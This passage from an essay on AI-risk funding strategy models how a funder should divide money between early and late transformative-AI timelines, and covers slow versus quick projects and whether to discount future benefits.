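The earlier comparison between research and savings implied that a funder should put all its money into one or the other, because it assumed that the last dollar of research achieves as much as the first. If research has diminishing returns, a funder should usually split its money between the two.

Suppose a funder can spend money now or invest it. Let *e* be the chance of an early transition, before the savings are ready, and *g* the factor by which savings grow before a late one. Let *d* be the share of today's work that is still useful at the late date. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, the funder should choose the share *x* to spend now that maximises

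*e* × log(*x*) + (1 − *e*) × log(*d* × *x* + *g* × (1 − *x*)).

The answer is

*x* = *e* × *g* / (*g* − *d*),

or everything, if this comes to more than one. When today's work will be useless later (*d* = 0), the best share is exactly *e*, so a funder who sees a 20% chance of an early transition should spend 20% now. This agrees with Hanson's advice to divide attention roughly in proportion to probability. If savings double and today's work keeps all its value, the funder should spend 40%, because the money then helps in both cases.

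The best division also depends on what other people will spend. If others will contribute nothing before an early transition but ten times the funder's present wealth before a late one, the funder's own savings will matter much less. The table shows the best share to spend now when savings double before the late date.

| Chance of an early transition | Today's work keeps all its value | Today's work keeps a tenth of its value | Keeps a tenth, and others contribute ten times as much later |
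|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% | 63% |
| 20% | 40% | 21% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 53% | 100% |

The last column shows that a funder can be justified in spending most of a fund on an early date that is probably wrong, but only while others neglect that date. If an early transition has a 10% chance and other people are already spending half the value of the fund on preparing for it, the best share to spend on the early date falls from 63% to about 18%. If they are spending 70% of the fund's value, the funder should save everything.

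The best plan for one funder therefore depends on the others' plans, which turns the problem into a game. Suppose two funders have $50 million each, and early work keeps all its value. One sees a 50% chance of an early transition and wants the two of them to spend the whole $100 million now. The other sees a 20% chance and wants them to spend $40 million in total. The first spends all its $50 million, and the second spends nothing because the total is already above $40 million. If each had divided its own money without considering the other's, they would have spent $70 million between them. If both funders also care about other causes, each may hold back in the hope that the other will pay.

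The model ignores some practical problems. A funder can rarely double its spending in a year without funding worse projects. Influence may also become more expensive as governments and large companies take an interest in AI, which is a reason to seek it early. But a funder who expects a clear warning has a reason to save some money for it, though there may be too few experienced people to hire by then.

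### Slow projects

Preparing for a late date often means starting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or building a career in government. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk undervalue these projects. In March he put the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project, such as the book he gives as an example, would keep about 80% of its value.

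Suppose a slow project would do three times as much good as the best quick one if it finished in time. After this reduction, it is still worth 2.4 times as much. Ord adds that the quick project may be worth more than this comparison suggests because few people are doing such work now. The slow project is still better if this neglect doubles the quick project's value, but not if it triples it. Ord guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years should keep to it about half the time.

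This reasoning depends on the timeline. The distribution that Ord cites for Kokotajlo put 63% of the probability before the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033. A project that pays off only then would keep 37% of its value and would be worth 1.1 times as much as the quick one, before any credit for neglectedness. The November forecasts were more urgent still. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down. Someone who shares these views has good reason to prefer quick projects, unless a slow one promises much more.

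Ord's examples of slow projects show that growth over a decade can be very valuable. In 2009 he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose these successes in hindsight, so they don't show that a new project is likely to do as well.

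A late transition would also happen in a world different from today's. Ord imagines one in 2035, by which time today's leading AI companies may have collapsed, China may have overtaken the West in making chips, and unemployment may have reached double digits. Someone preparing for that world should focus less on measures designed for today's companies and give more consideration to laws that no legislature would pass now.

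Preparation for an early transition is more likely to help with a late one than the other way around. Better protection against the theft of AI models, for example, would be useful in 2028, and the people who build it could adapt it if the transition came later. But a degree course that opens in 2028 would produce no graduates in time for a transition that year. This is another reason to start with the early date when a project could serve both.

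But public warnings about an early date can damage preparation for a late one, as Hanson feared. Ord expects some people to dismiss the subject if nothing dramatic happens in 2027, because they won't have thought of that year as one possible date among many. A campaign can reduce this risk by saying that AI could transform the world within a few years but may well take longer, even if this makes a weaker headline.

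Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. This standard is sensible for a government, which can run an emergency team and a fifteen-year training programme at once, but too strict for one person, who may have to choose between them. The aim should be for enough people to prepare for each date, and Cotton-Barratt likewise suggests separate efforts instead of one strategy that tries to serve every date.

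### Whether later benefits count for less

Economists usually discount future benefits, which means counting them for less the later they come. At 3% a year, a benefit 50 years from now counts for 1 / 1.03<sup>50</sup>, or about 23%, of the same benefit today. If the $5 billion programme's expected benefit of $10 billion all came in 50 years, it would be worth about $2.3 billion now, and the programme would fail the basic test.

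Whether this is right depends on the reason for discounting. One reason is pure time preference, which gives less weight to a benefit because it comes later. Many philosophers reject this when the benefit goes to other people. At 3% a year, one death today would count as much as about four deaths 50 years from now or 19 deaths a century from now, though each later victim would lose just as much. People may be impatient about their own pleasures, but that doesn't seem to give them a right to care less about other people's lives because they live later.

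A defender can reply that people do care more about those close to them, and that a society which gave all future generations equal weight might have to make enormous sacrifices for them. This difficulty is real, but it is a better reason to limit what the present generation must give up than to adopt a fixed rate. Under a steady 3% rate, people born in 200 years also count for far less than people born in 150, although nobody alive today is close to either group.

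Uncertainty about survival is a different reason to discount later benefits. As Cotton-Barratt notes, people may not be around to face a later risk, or some unforeseen event may ruin their preparations. This discount doesn't imply that later people matter less, because it reflects only the chance that nobody receives the benefit. It may be small. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity has about an 89% chance of surviving the next 50 years, and the programme's benefit falls from $10 billion to $8.9 billion, which still exceeds its cost. Events that ruin a preparation without killing everyone are probably more common. At 2% a year, they would leave a 36% chance that the preparation lasts 50 years, reducing the benefit to about $3.6 billion.

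People should also avoid counting the same risk twice. If a timeline already includes the chance that AI arrives before a project is finished, the discount for survival should cover only other dangers.

A separate reason to discount future costs is that people can invest money. At a return of 3% a year above inflation, about $1.5 billion set aside today would pay for the $5 billion programme in 40 years. This can favour saving over spending now, but it has no bearing on how much future lives matter.

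For most current forecasts, the discount rate matters less than neglectedness. At 3% a year, a benefit in 2040 keeps about two-thirds of its value, whereas the amount of work others will do can change a project's value tenfold. The discount rate matters more in preparing for dates after 2065, when a benefit would keep less than a third of its value.
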